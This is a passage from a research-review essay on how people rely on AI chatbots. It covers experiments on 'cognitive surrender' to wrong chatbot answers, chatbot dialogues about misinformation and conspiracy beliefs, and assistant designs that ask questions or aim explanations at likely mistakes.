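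Shaw and Nave could not observe how much anyone scrutinised an answer, so they inferred it from the result. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73 percent of these cases counted as surrender and 20 percent as offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

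This is a rough way to tell surrender from offloading. A person might think hard about the chatbot's explanation, find it convincing and still count as having surrendered. Another might ignore the explanation and solve the puzzle alone, yet count as offloading even though she did all the thinking herself. The claim that people stopped thinking depends on these labels, although the accuracy results don't.

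### A bonus and immediate feedback

The third experiment recruited 450 people online. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle, which came at a random point.

| Third experiment (percent) | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
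|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0 | 42.3 |
| Rejected correct advice after opening the chat | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often, and they also rejected correct advice less often. They must have judged at least some of the answers individually, because general suspicion of the chatbot would have made them reject more correct advice too, and knowing that it was wrong about half the time would not have helped them pick out the wrong answers. This is encouraging, because readers need to judge individual answers when a chatbot is sometimes wrong.

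The last row of the table makes the result less impressive as a remedy for overreliance. The bonus and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points on the puzzle without a chatbot, but by only 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. Wrong advice left the control group 12 points below its unassisted accuracy, and the group with the bonus and feedback 19 points below. The difference between 12 and 19 could be chance, since each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. But there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm of wrong advice relative to working alone. People seem to have got better at the puzzles in general, and someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject a chatbot's answer of 10 cents.

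Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. The money alone might have made checking seem worth the effort. The feedback could also have helped, by teaching someone who copied "10 cents" both that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the obvious answer to these puzzles is wrong. The second lesson is useful even without a chatbot. Separating the effects of the bonus and the feedback would take four groups: bonus only, feedback only, both, and neither. Comparing the existing groups on their first puzzle would also help, because nobody had received any feedback by then.

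### Feedback without money, and money without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two possible answers. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently accurate chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the accurate chatbot 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent, so they had not learned which kind to trust.

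This is good evidence that feedback matters, but these participants could succeed by learning to ignore a chatbot that was always wrong, without judging any of its arguments. A record of accuracy also did not increase the chatbot's influence significantly more in a conversation than in a one-line hint. That suggests people were learning how reliable the chatbot was rather than how to assess what it told them.

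In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), money without feedback helped a little. The researchers asked participants about small details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Among people with AI advice, the money raised the share of correct answers from 7–11 percent to 14–17 percent. People without AI got 27–33 percent right.

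Access to AI also made people much less willing to admit that they didn't know. In the first experiment, which had no bonus, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the chatbot declined only 6 percent. Declining to accept a claim without good evidence is part of critical thinking, and the bonus restored only a little of people's willingness to do so.

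A badly designed bonus can also stop people from taking good advice. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a fixed bonus cut reliance on AI from 0.73 to 0.30 on tasks where the AI was better than people. Some participants said they solved tasks themselves just to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by paying for correct answers, regardless of how people reached them.

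### Who followed the chatbot most

After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave measured how much people trusted AI, how much they enjoyed effortful thinking ("need for cognition"), and how well they did on a two-minute reasoning test. When the chatbot was wrong, people one standard deviation higher in trust had about four times the odds of following it rather than rejecting its answer and solving the puzzle. People who enjoyed effortful thinking more, or who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test, had less than half the odds of following it.

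The result for trust fits the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which people who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. But the trust result is a correlation, and people rated their trust only after using the chatbot, so their experience with it could have changed their ratings. The result for reasoning scores also has a simpler explanation. People who find these puzzles hard would often have given the tempting answer without any help, and the chatbot supported that answer.

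### When it makes sense to defer

The main objection to calling this surrender is that trusting a source that is usually right can be sensible. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the philosophical version, called the track-record argument. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often if you adopt its answers without mixing in your own judgement. Participants had probably seen ChatGPT answer many questions correctly, and nobody had told them that this one was rigged. Chatbots now rarely get such short puzzles wrong unless someone instructs them to, so a habit that lowered people's scores by 14 points in half of these trials might make almost no difference in ordinary use.

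The results of the first experiment can be used to estimate how reliable a chatbot has to be before it helps. If it is right with probability p, and people treat it as they did in the experiment, then:

accuracy with the chatbot = p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5

People would solve more of the puzzles with the chatbot than the 45.8 percent they solved alone if it were right more than about 36 percent of the time. If it were right 95 percent of the time, they would solve about 69 percent, and more if they consulted it more often.

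People can also make mistakes by trusting AI too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so rejecting the AI's advice introduced a mistake more often than it fixed one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to be helped, but were misled in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

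Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Nave said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that it makes sense when the AI is right. But a user can't know in advance which answers are right, and a good average record doesn't help them notice when they have moved to a subject where AI is less accurate. Shaw said on the same call that people who find AI reliable for coding may start to rely on it for such subjects.

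Lange responds to the track-record argument by saying that people should treat an AI's answer as one reason among others. They should stop deferring if the AI keeps making mistakes, or if they have evidence the AI may have missed. Anyone can get that kind of evidence in a few seconds by adding $1.10 and 10 cents. In the third experiment, people with feedback could also see that copying the chatbot kept producing wrong answers, and they still followed 58 percent of its wrong advice. That figure includes the early puzzles, before they had learned much about the chatbot. Even so, the track-record argument is much weaker here than in the first experiment, where people had no such warning.

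Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI in their experiments can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. This goes too far, since participants didn't know that, and whether it is reasonable to trust a source depends on what people know about it at the time.

### From puzzles to articles

These experiments show that many people will accept a wrong answer that they could have checked in seconds. A chatbot's verdict on whether an article's argument is sound is harder to check. The reader might have to find the study that the article cites, or know enough about the subject to think of another explanation. But the wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments were the ones that people already found tempting. A chatbot's mistake about an article may contradict what the reader believes, which could make it easier to notice.

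Readers also rarely find out whether they were right. If a chatbot's summary of a trade dispute leaves out the main counter-argument, nobody tells the reader who accepted it. A study in which people checked news with a chatbot for a month is closer to ordinary reading than one in which they did seven puzzles in one sitting.

Shaw and Nave didn't test whether people stayed more careful after the bonus and feedback stopped. The puzzle without a chatbot can't show this, because it came during the session and carried the same bonus. But its position was random, so comparing people who got it early with those who got it late could hint at whether they learned from the feedback. If they did, the late group should have gained more. Position should matter much less if the money simply made people try harder.

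In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form an answer first and then use AI to challenge it. The three experiments didn't test this advice. Jones and colleagues' participants all answered before they talked to the chatbot, and a consistently wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48 percent of the time when they got no feedback. But the questions were hard. Students in a trial run got only 47 percent right, about the same as guessing, so many participants had little reason to keep their first answer.

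## A month of checking news with a chatbot

Shaw advises people to form an answer first and then let AI challenge it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried something similar in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes in all. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Belief fell more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second. Two months later, participants in the first study had not gone back to their old beliefs.

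These figures predate a correction. In June 2026 Science, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had put stray rows in their public dataset. The main finding seems to hold. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a drop in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

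Rani, Danry and colleagues built a similar chatbot for news and tested whether people who used it also got better at spotting false news on their own (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, 2026). The 67 participants judged news about 21 points more accurately while they had the chatbot. But when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, they did about 15 points worse at week 4 than at week 0.

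### Correcting a belief and teaching a skill

Suppose a man believes that the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave in the photographs. A chatbot corrects his belief by explaining that a rod along the top held the flag out. If he later sees a strange detail in another photograph and looks for an ordinary explanation before suspecting a plot, he has also learned a skill. Costello and colleagues set out only to correct beliefs people already held, which they describe as a different goal from making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

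One of their results does look a little like evidence of a skill. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories, which most of the conversations didn't discuss, fell by about 3 points on average, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. But all 15 theories were false, so the result would have been the same if people had just become more doubtful about everything.

To measure how well readers tell true claims from false ones, researchers have to test them on a mix of both. They often call this skill discernment. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the gap between how believable people find true claims and how believable they find false ones. A reader who starts rating every claim two points lower has become more cynical, but her discernment is the same as before.

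A chatbot can also move people toward false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. Someone who ends up with a true belief after such a conversation may hold it because of the instructions the model happened to be given.

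### From "Fake 60" to "Real 100"

Participants in Rani and colleagues' study judged whether captioned news images were real or fake and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The items came from a dataset that Huang, Dugan and colleagues (2024) describe in *MiRAGeNews*. The real items were photographs and captions from the New York Times. For the fake ones, GPT-4 wrote misleading captions and the image generator Midjourney made matching pictures.

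One participant saw a real photograph of people voting in a village in Kyrgyzstan and rated it fake, with a confidence of 60. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, replied that credible outlets had reported the vote, and asked why the participant doubted it. The participant thought the soldiers made the picture look staged. The chatbot answered that soldiers often guard elections in unstable countries. Over the next few rounds, the participant asked whether the soldiers might be a militia, what the building was, and whether Kyrgyzstan was a democracy, and the chatbot answered each question. The participant then rated the item real, with a confidence of 100.

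Conversations could last up to nine rounds. Rani and colleagues instructed the chatbot to persuade people of the correct answer. If someone's first rating was right, the chatbot supported it.

The participant had noticed something odd and asked sensible questions about it, which is a good start on critical thinking. But the best evidence was that newspapers had reported the vote, and only the chatbot could look for those reports. According to its instructions, users could not look anything up or read its sources. Knowing to check other outlets would therefore have been of little use when the participant judged the next photograph alone.

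Participants could learn even less from other conversations. One participant was 50 percent confident that a photograph of aircraft wreckage was real. The chatbot opened by confirming that it was, and the participant's confidence rose to 100 percent. Another participant doubted a caption accusing the World Economic Forum of exploiting the financial system. The chatbot answered questions about who runs the forum and why, but never gave a reason to think the item was fake. The participant still became more confident that it was.

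### Before, with and after

Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people online in the US and UK. After 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, 67 remained. Their month of AI use consisted of 12 conversations over three sessions of about 40 minutes each, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had three measurements.

| Measurement | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Four items, alone | 6.8 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, not significant |
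| With AI | The same four items, after discussing them | 21.3 points higher than before the discussion |
| After AI | Four new items, alone | 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0 |

The gain with the chatbot was 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. These are gains in assisted performance, and they are unsurprising because a well-informed chatbot had argued for the right answer.

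The decline after AI use came almost entirely from the fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points from one session to the next. Accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more willing to call items real, they should also have got more of the real ones right. They didn't, which suggests that they got worse at telling the two apart, unless they already recognised nearly all the real items and had little room to improve.

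### Why people got worse after using the chatbot but not clearly before it

People lost 15 points on one unassisted test but showed no significant loss on another, possibly because of when they took each test. They took the after-AI test minutes after using the chatbot, but by the before-AI test at week 4 they had gone two weeks without it. People might become less vigilant while a chatbot does the checking, then recover after time away from it. Liu and colleagues also found that people performed worse right after losing their AI, and they too had no evidence about how long the effect lasted.

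On that reading, the participants did not lose a skill, because a loss should have shown up at the start of the next session. Rani and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", but the before-AI test, the better measure of long-term ability, doesn't clearly show a decline.

The other explanation is that both scores fell and the study was too small to detect the smaller decline. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the before-AI score runs from a 15.3-point decline to a 1.7-point gain, so it includes a decline as large as the one measured after AI use. The two measured declines differ by 8.5 points. A rough calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval from about −4 to +21 for that difference, so the true declines could easily be the same size. Rani and colleagues report no test of whether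 they differ.

Under either explanation, people didn't learn much. If discussing news with the chatbot at weeks 0 and 2 had taught them to spot fakes, the scores they got before using the AI should have risen by week 4, but the upper end of the interval is a rise of less than two points. The data support the second half of the paper's title, that the dialogues build no lasting skill, better than they support the claim that the dialogues damage skill.

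### Four items at a time

Each person judged only four new items after using the chatbot, two real and two fake, so a fall of 15.3 points means about 0.6 fewer correct answers. One person's scores over three such tests are mostly luck, and only the average over everyone is informative. Given the standard error that Rani and colleagues report, that average fall could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 24 points. The 15.3 appears to come from the same straight line that they fitted through all three sessions, not from subtracting one session's score from another's, so their comparison of week 4 with week 0 is not separate evidence of a decline.

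The number of ratings is unclear. Sixty-seven people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce 804 ratings for each kind of measurement, but the paper reports 1,512. The statistics for the main result imply about 657, which would make sense if the researchers started with 804 and removed items that people recognised.

The items were hard. Huang and colleagues showed 112 graduate students items from the same dataset, and the students detected 60 percent of the generated images and 54 percent of the generated captions, not far above guessing. On material like this, a few difficult fakes can change an average a lot. Rani and colleagues chose at random from only 49 items, which should even out the difficulty if every session drew on the same pool. If the sessions used different items, a harder batch at week 4 could look like a loss of ability, because their model adjusts for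 differences between people but not between items.

The researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot got wrong, leaving 49. The participants therefore practised with a chatbot that was much more reliable on these items than Shaw and Nave's, and we can't tell from the study whether they would have caught its mistakes.

Fatigue and boredom together may also explain the decline in after-AI scores over the month. People took the after-AI test at the end of a session in which they had exchanged about 36 messages with the chatbot, for a flat payment of $8. Tiredness alone doesn't explain the decline, since they were presumably tired at week 0 too. But by the third session the task was no longer new, and they may have hurried through the last four items to finish. That would leave the before-AI scores mostly unchanged.

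Rani and colleagues measured the decline from the after-AI test at week 0, which people took after four conversations with the chatbot. If those conversations gave them a brief boost, some of the later decline was that boost wearing off. A group that judged the same news on the same schedule without a chatbot would settle much of this, but the study had none, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody therefore knows whether people who judged fake photographs three times in a month would have done any better without AI.

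### A larger study with a control group

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a control group and about 2,200 participants in the US, India and Singapore. Participants saw real photographs with false captions. Some then used a chatbot that took them through a fixed series of checks, asking a question at each step before it gave a verdict. Others got a written explanation, links to sources, or no correction.

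Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was 0.097 standard deviations better than the control group's, a very small effect. A week later, when everyone judged items without help, the advantage had disappeared. The chatbot group's discernment fell the most relative to the control group's, though its initial advantage had also been the largest. In India, this relative decline extended even to claims the chatbot had never discussed, which Jaidka and colleagues take as a hint that the conversations did some harm.

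They cite Rani and colleagues' result in support, describing it as a loss of accuracy "four weeks later without the system". This is misleading because those participants had used the system minutes before the test. Both studies support the more modest point that a chatbot can help people judge the claims it discusses without improving their judgement when they later work without it.

Discernment may be hard to teach even without a chatbot. In an experiment with 749 US adults, Guo and colleagues had some participants read about common persuasion strategies in false claims, such as appeals to fear, and practise spotting them. The briefing also reminded some of them that a persuasive style doesn't prove a claim false. Those who got the reminder scored 0.23 points better on discernment, on a seven-point scale, than people who had no briefing, but that difference could easily be chance. On unfamiliar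 claims the gain was 0.42 points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80, and belief in true claims did not fall. The benefit was modest, but it appeared on the claims where readers have the least knowledge to rely on. Nobody tested whether it lasted.

### Conversations that went with better judgement

Rani and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with better or worse detection of fakes. A language model labelled each conversation for 21 features, such as whether the chatbot asked a guiding question like "What details can you verify?" The table shows how strongly some of these features correlated with accuracy on fake items.

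| What the chatbot did | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Kept probing the person's answers | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Asked about flaws in the image | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Asked what the person already knew | +0.23 | +0.17 |
| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |

Guiding questions were associated with worse results during the conversation but better results when people worked alone, as one would expect of a desirable difficulty, a challenge that hinders performance during practice but improves learning. Asking about confidence was associated with the worst results afterwards, and the reason isn't obvious.

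These correlations are weak evidence about cause. The counts behind them imply only 48 labelled cases, and with 21 features some correlations will look strong by chance. Guiding questions also had their strongest correlation, +0.46, with accuracy before the conversation. At week 0 the chatbot can't have caused that, because nobody had talked to it yet. The chatbot received each person's first rating before it replied, so it may have asked guiding questions when people were already right and argued when they were wrong. That would also explain why giving the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy beforehand (−0.31).

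Participants' messages also changed over the month, with the share expressing agreement rising from 23.0 percent to 28.5 percent. Rani and colleagues read this as growing reliance, but they measured agreement by counting keywords, including "yes" and "okay", which people also type when they want to move on.

In written comments, 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to trusting it, and some of them felt they had learned to check several sources. The researchers classed another 14 as having become dependent on it. One of the 14 wrote that the chatbot had checked the sources "for me, so I was fairly passive in this process". The paper also quotes this participant as an example of people who grew more sceptical of the chatbot, so the groups are less distinct than they sound. But the comment illustrates the problem well, because the chatbot had told this person to compare several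 sources and then compared them itself. Rani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should ask questions instead, citing a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues that randomly assigned people to receive questions or explanations.

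## Assistants that ask questions instead of giving explanations

The experiment that Rani and colleagues cite is an early test of whether an AI should ask instead of tell. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge short arguments about divisive social issues. Some had no help, some saw an AI's explanation, and some saw the same information turned into a question. People who saw questions were the best at recognising flawed arguments, even though the AI that gave the explanations was always right. (The project's own page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number of participants as 210.)

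### The same flaw as a statement and as a question

Participants judged whether each argument was logically valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its reasons, whether or not they are true. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for software designers, shows one of the arguments with its question. The table contains shortened versions of both, and an invented explanation for comparison.

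| Version | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| Argument alone | Government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended up being repealed. |
| With an explanation | The argument is invalid because the failure of one bill doesn't show that other measures would fail. |
| With a question | If one bill in Britain didn't achieve it, does it follow that no other government action could? |

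It helps to split this argument into parts. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides an argument into a claim, grounds (the evidence for it) and a warrant (the assumption that links the two). Here the claim is that governments can't create equality of opportunity, and the grounds are that one bill was repealed. The warrant is that if one bill fails, everything else will fail too.

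People often leave the warrant unstated, so a reader has to notice it before she can doubt it. Here the question includes the warrant, in a form that almost invites the answer "no". She still has to see why the warrant is false, but she doesn't have to notice it, which was the hard part for people in the tumour experiment. A less leading question, such as "What would have to be true for the repeal to support this conclusion?", would leave her to find the warrant herself. Some readers would fail, and Danry and colleagues' result doesn't show how many.

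The argument's evidence is also false, because Britain never repealed its Equality Act 2010. The question leaves this out by design, since it tests only validity, but the error should matter to someone deciding whether to believe the claim. A reader working out whether the conclusion follows may be less likely to check whether the Act was repealed.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for another argument, that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half of the participants thought the argument was logically correct when they read it as a statement. When asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive, 70 percent spotted the faulty generalisation. The article doesn't make clear whether the apparent rise from 50 to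 70 percent is a comparison with people who saw an explanation or with people who saw no feedback. It also describes the argument as the AI's output, although the AI only commented on it.

Danry and colleagues' abstract and the project page report a gain only for flawed arguments, which suggests no clear gain for valid ones. This matters because repeatedly asking people "does it follow?" might just make them answer "no" more often. The invented scores below show two ways the same gain on flawed arguments could come about.

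| Correct answers (invented) | No help | Questions improve judgement | Questions increase suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments, out of 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Valid arguments, out of 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Total, out of 20 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

A reader who has only become more suspicious might, for example, catch two more bad arguments but also reject two more good ones. According to the project page, people who saw questions wanted more information before deciding. That is a good habit, but general suspicion would produce it too.

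Since the AI was always right, anyone who accepted its explanations should have got nearly every argument right. The people who saw explanations must have ignored or rejected some of them, which is the opposite of the mistake Shaw and Nave's participants made. Because the AI made no errors, the experiment can't show whether questions would help readers catch them. Questions might help, because a reader can answer a misguided one with "yes, it does follow", but they can also make a reader doubt an argument for no good reason.

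People also made this gain with help, since they had the question in front of them while they judged. A reader who has learned the skill would ask whether one case proves a rule without an AI prompting her. The closest evidence on whether readers learn this comes from Rani and colleagues' conversations, where guiding questions correlated with better unassisted judgement afterwards, though the sample was small.

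### Why leaving a step to the reader might help

A reader can accept or ignore an explanation without thinking about it, but to answer a question she has to supply the reason herself. Producing an answer can also help memory, since students who had to produce a vocabulary word remembered it better than students who reviewed it. In *Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) argue that decision-support software should question its users, partly because an interruption can move people from habitual to analytical thinking. They sort useful questions by the part of the reasoning they address, such as its information, assumptions, consequences or point of view. For example, "Is the data up to date?" and "Does one failure prove the rule?" direct a reader to different parts of the reasoning.

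It may not matter much whether the AI phrases its feedback as a question. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina studied decisions about nutrition, where an explanation might point out that avocados are a significant source of fat. People who got both the AI's choice and its explanation did not get better at deciding for themselves. People who got only the explanation, and had to work out the choice from it, learned more than people who were just told whether their answers were right. It seems an explanation can teach people something if it leaves them to work out the answer.

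The Othello experiment suggests the same thing, though its evidence is also only correlational. Li and colleagues found that people did better on their own afterwards if the assistant had more often explained the current position (a correlation of +0.23), and worse if it had more often supplied the next move (−0.24).

However, leaving out the answer doesn't always improve decisions. Fischer and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which showing physicians evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy. The physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but greater confidence isn't an improvement if the decisions are no better.

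### When the reader doesn't know the answer

Questions did poorly in a fact-checking experiment. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. After giving a first answer, participants could ask for advice, which they did in 77 percent of trials, and then change their answer. The advice came in one of eight styles, including a direct answer built from the key evidence on Wikipedia, a step-by-step explanation, and Socratic questions about missing evidence.

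Accuracy improved most with direct answers and step-by-step explanations. People spent about 18 seconds longer on a claim when they got Socratic questions than when they got a direct answer, and they changed fewer of their answers after questions than after any other style of advice.

The kind of claim probably explains much of this. If the claim is that the television series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, asking where the characters live helps someone who has watched the series but forgotten to think about it, but not anyone else. In Danry and colleagues' study, the argument itself contained everything participants needed. Readers of most news articles need both a reminder and some facts, because they have to notice that a figure needs a comparison and then find out how it compares.

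Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory, and the ranking of the eight styles is weak evidence. Each style appeared with only five claims, the same five for everyone, so the questions may have appeared with claims on which people had less reason to change their answers. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand, so a chatbot that could follow up on a reader's reply might do better than a single fixed question.

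People's accuracy improved modestly even after advice designed to mislead or seem absurd. Perhaps they saw through it and looked at the claim more carefully. But if bad advice helps too, some of the benefit of any advice may come from taking a second look.

### Answering before the AI does

Another way to leave work to the reader is to hide the AI's answer until she has given her own. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 as a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Some versions delayed the AI's explanation or gave it only on request. According to Fischer and colleagues, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but didn't eliminate it.

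Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) write in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that cognitive forcing led users to rate the experience significantly worse, and that people generally dislike getting an AI's help after they have already decided. This is understandable, because the effort can feel wasted if the AI agrees, and if it disagrees, the person has to defend her answer or admit a mistake.

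A reader who has written "the closure worked, because sales went up" can compare her answer with the chatbot's view. If she reads the chatbot's view first, she may find it obvious and never learn that she would have missed the problem. But answering first helps little if the answer is a guess, as it was for many people in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

Gerlich's experiment on writing about democracy used training, not software, to get people to think before they opened ChatGPT. The training also taught other habits, such as reviewing the finished argument, so even if it improved people's reasoning, it isn't clear that thinking first was what helped. A fairer test of Shaw's advice would randomly assign people to write a provisional answer before or after seeing the chatbot's, and keep everything else the same.

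Training also depends on the reader's willpower, unlike a design that hides the AI's answer. Someone who may well think first when they have an hour can still ask ChatGPT for a verdict when they have only five minutes.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

In a 2025 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues gave people the AI's answer at once and changed the explanation. The 628 participants had to recommend exercise for different people. Suppose someone with a bad knee wants to get fitter, the AI recommends swimming, and most people would have said running. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of swimming, while a contrastive explanation gives the reason swimming is better than running, which is that it puts less strain on the knee. The contrastive explanation is shorter and addresses what someone who would have chosen running had overlooked.

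To write such an explanation, the software has to predict what people are likely to get wrong. Buçinca and colleagues used one model to choose the best exercise and another to predict what an average person would choose. The software then picked out the features on which the two choices differed, and a language model turned those into a sentence or two, adding some common knowledge to connect them.

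The researchers compared five groups. One had no AI, and one had ordinary explanations. The other three had contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random alternative, or the answer the participant had just given.

People who saw the comparison with a predicted choice became significantly better at choosing exercises on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. This is better evidence of learning than Danry and colleagues' result, because it concerns unassisted performance. The explanation also gave the answer away, so the result is some evidence against the idea that people learn only if they have to produce the reason themselves. People may do some of that reasoning when an explanation addresses a mistake they were about to make. For example, they might notice that they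 had been thinking of choosing running, and see why it was wrong.

The other comparisons are less certain. Predicted choices led to more learning than random ones, but the difference was marginally significant, so it isn't clear how much the prediction contributed. People who answered first and then saw their answer compared with the AI's felt less competent and less in control than people who saw a predicted choice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or learning. If that result holds up, designers could get the benefit of answering first by showing a predicted choice instead, at least where people's mistakes are easy to predict.

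That condition is harder to meet for articles than for exercise. Many readers of the article about closing the city centre to cars would take the rise in sales as proof, and a chatbot could explain why it isn't. But another reader might distrust the sales figures, or think that 8 percent is too small to matter, and a comparison aimed at the average reader wouldn't address her view. Buçinca and colleagues also measured only short-term effects, so we don't know whether people retained what they learned.

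### Provocations

Some designers attach critiques, which they call provocations, to the AI's own output to stop people from accepting a result just because it looks finished. For example, if a chatbot picked the five best articles on rent control, a note beside the list might read, "All five were written by economists. Would a tenants' group have chosen others?" Sarkar, one of the researchers behind the Microsoft survey, has argued for AI that challenges its users in this way.

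*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from earlier studies that such critiques can make people scrutinise AI output more and think more about their own thinking when they draw up shortlists. This doesn't mean they choose better shortlists, since a person can examine a list carefully and still keep a bad one.

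Von Davier and colleagues argue that provocations work better when they draw on knowledge of the subject, and they describe two systems of their own. ArtBot discusses paintings, and might ask whether a viewer's interpretation changes once she knows the artist was working during a revolution. Thirteen people tried it. Privy helps software developers plan for privacy risks, and its questions come from established lists of such risks. Twelve practitioners used a version with a language model and 12 used one without.

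A question about the revolution gives the viewer a fact to think with, which a plain "Why?" does not. This is a sensible response to the problem in Sabouri and colleagues' experiment, where people lacked the facts that a question asked for. But von Davier and colleagues didn't compare their provocations with general ones, and only "speculate" that simply asking "Why?" would have led to less reflection. They report what they observed and what users told them, with no score for critical thinking. In the original studies, ArtBot's users wrote short reflections on the paintings, and privacy experts graded the plans people made with Privy. A better plan made with Privy shows that the developer did well with help, but they might still overlook the same risks without it.

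### Questions that people resent or skip

Some users of both systems wanted answers. ArtBot's users sometimes asked for the curator's interpretation, and some of Privy's expected a complete privacy report from a short description of their product. Experts occasionally found the questions condescending, while beginners sometimes treated the systems as authorities. A beginner who assumes that the AI already has the answer may try to guess it instead of judging the evidence.

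A browser tool called Iffy-Or-Not met similar resistance. It picks out possible fallacies in web pages and suggests questions for the reader to consider. In a study with 18 people, *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) found that the tool made them more attentive to what they read and gave them questions that broadened their perspectives. Some participants disliked it because it didn't suit what they were trying to find out or how they liked to think. Someone who opens an article to learn when a law takes effect has little use for a question about the author's assumptions.

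People don't always resent the extra work of answering questions. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), Socratic tutoring took about twice as long as explanations, yet learners rated it as less burdensome. However, these learners had come to practise, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about an article.

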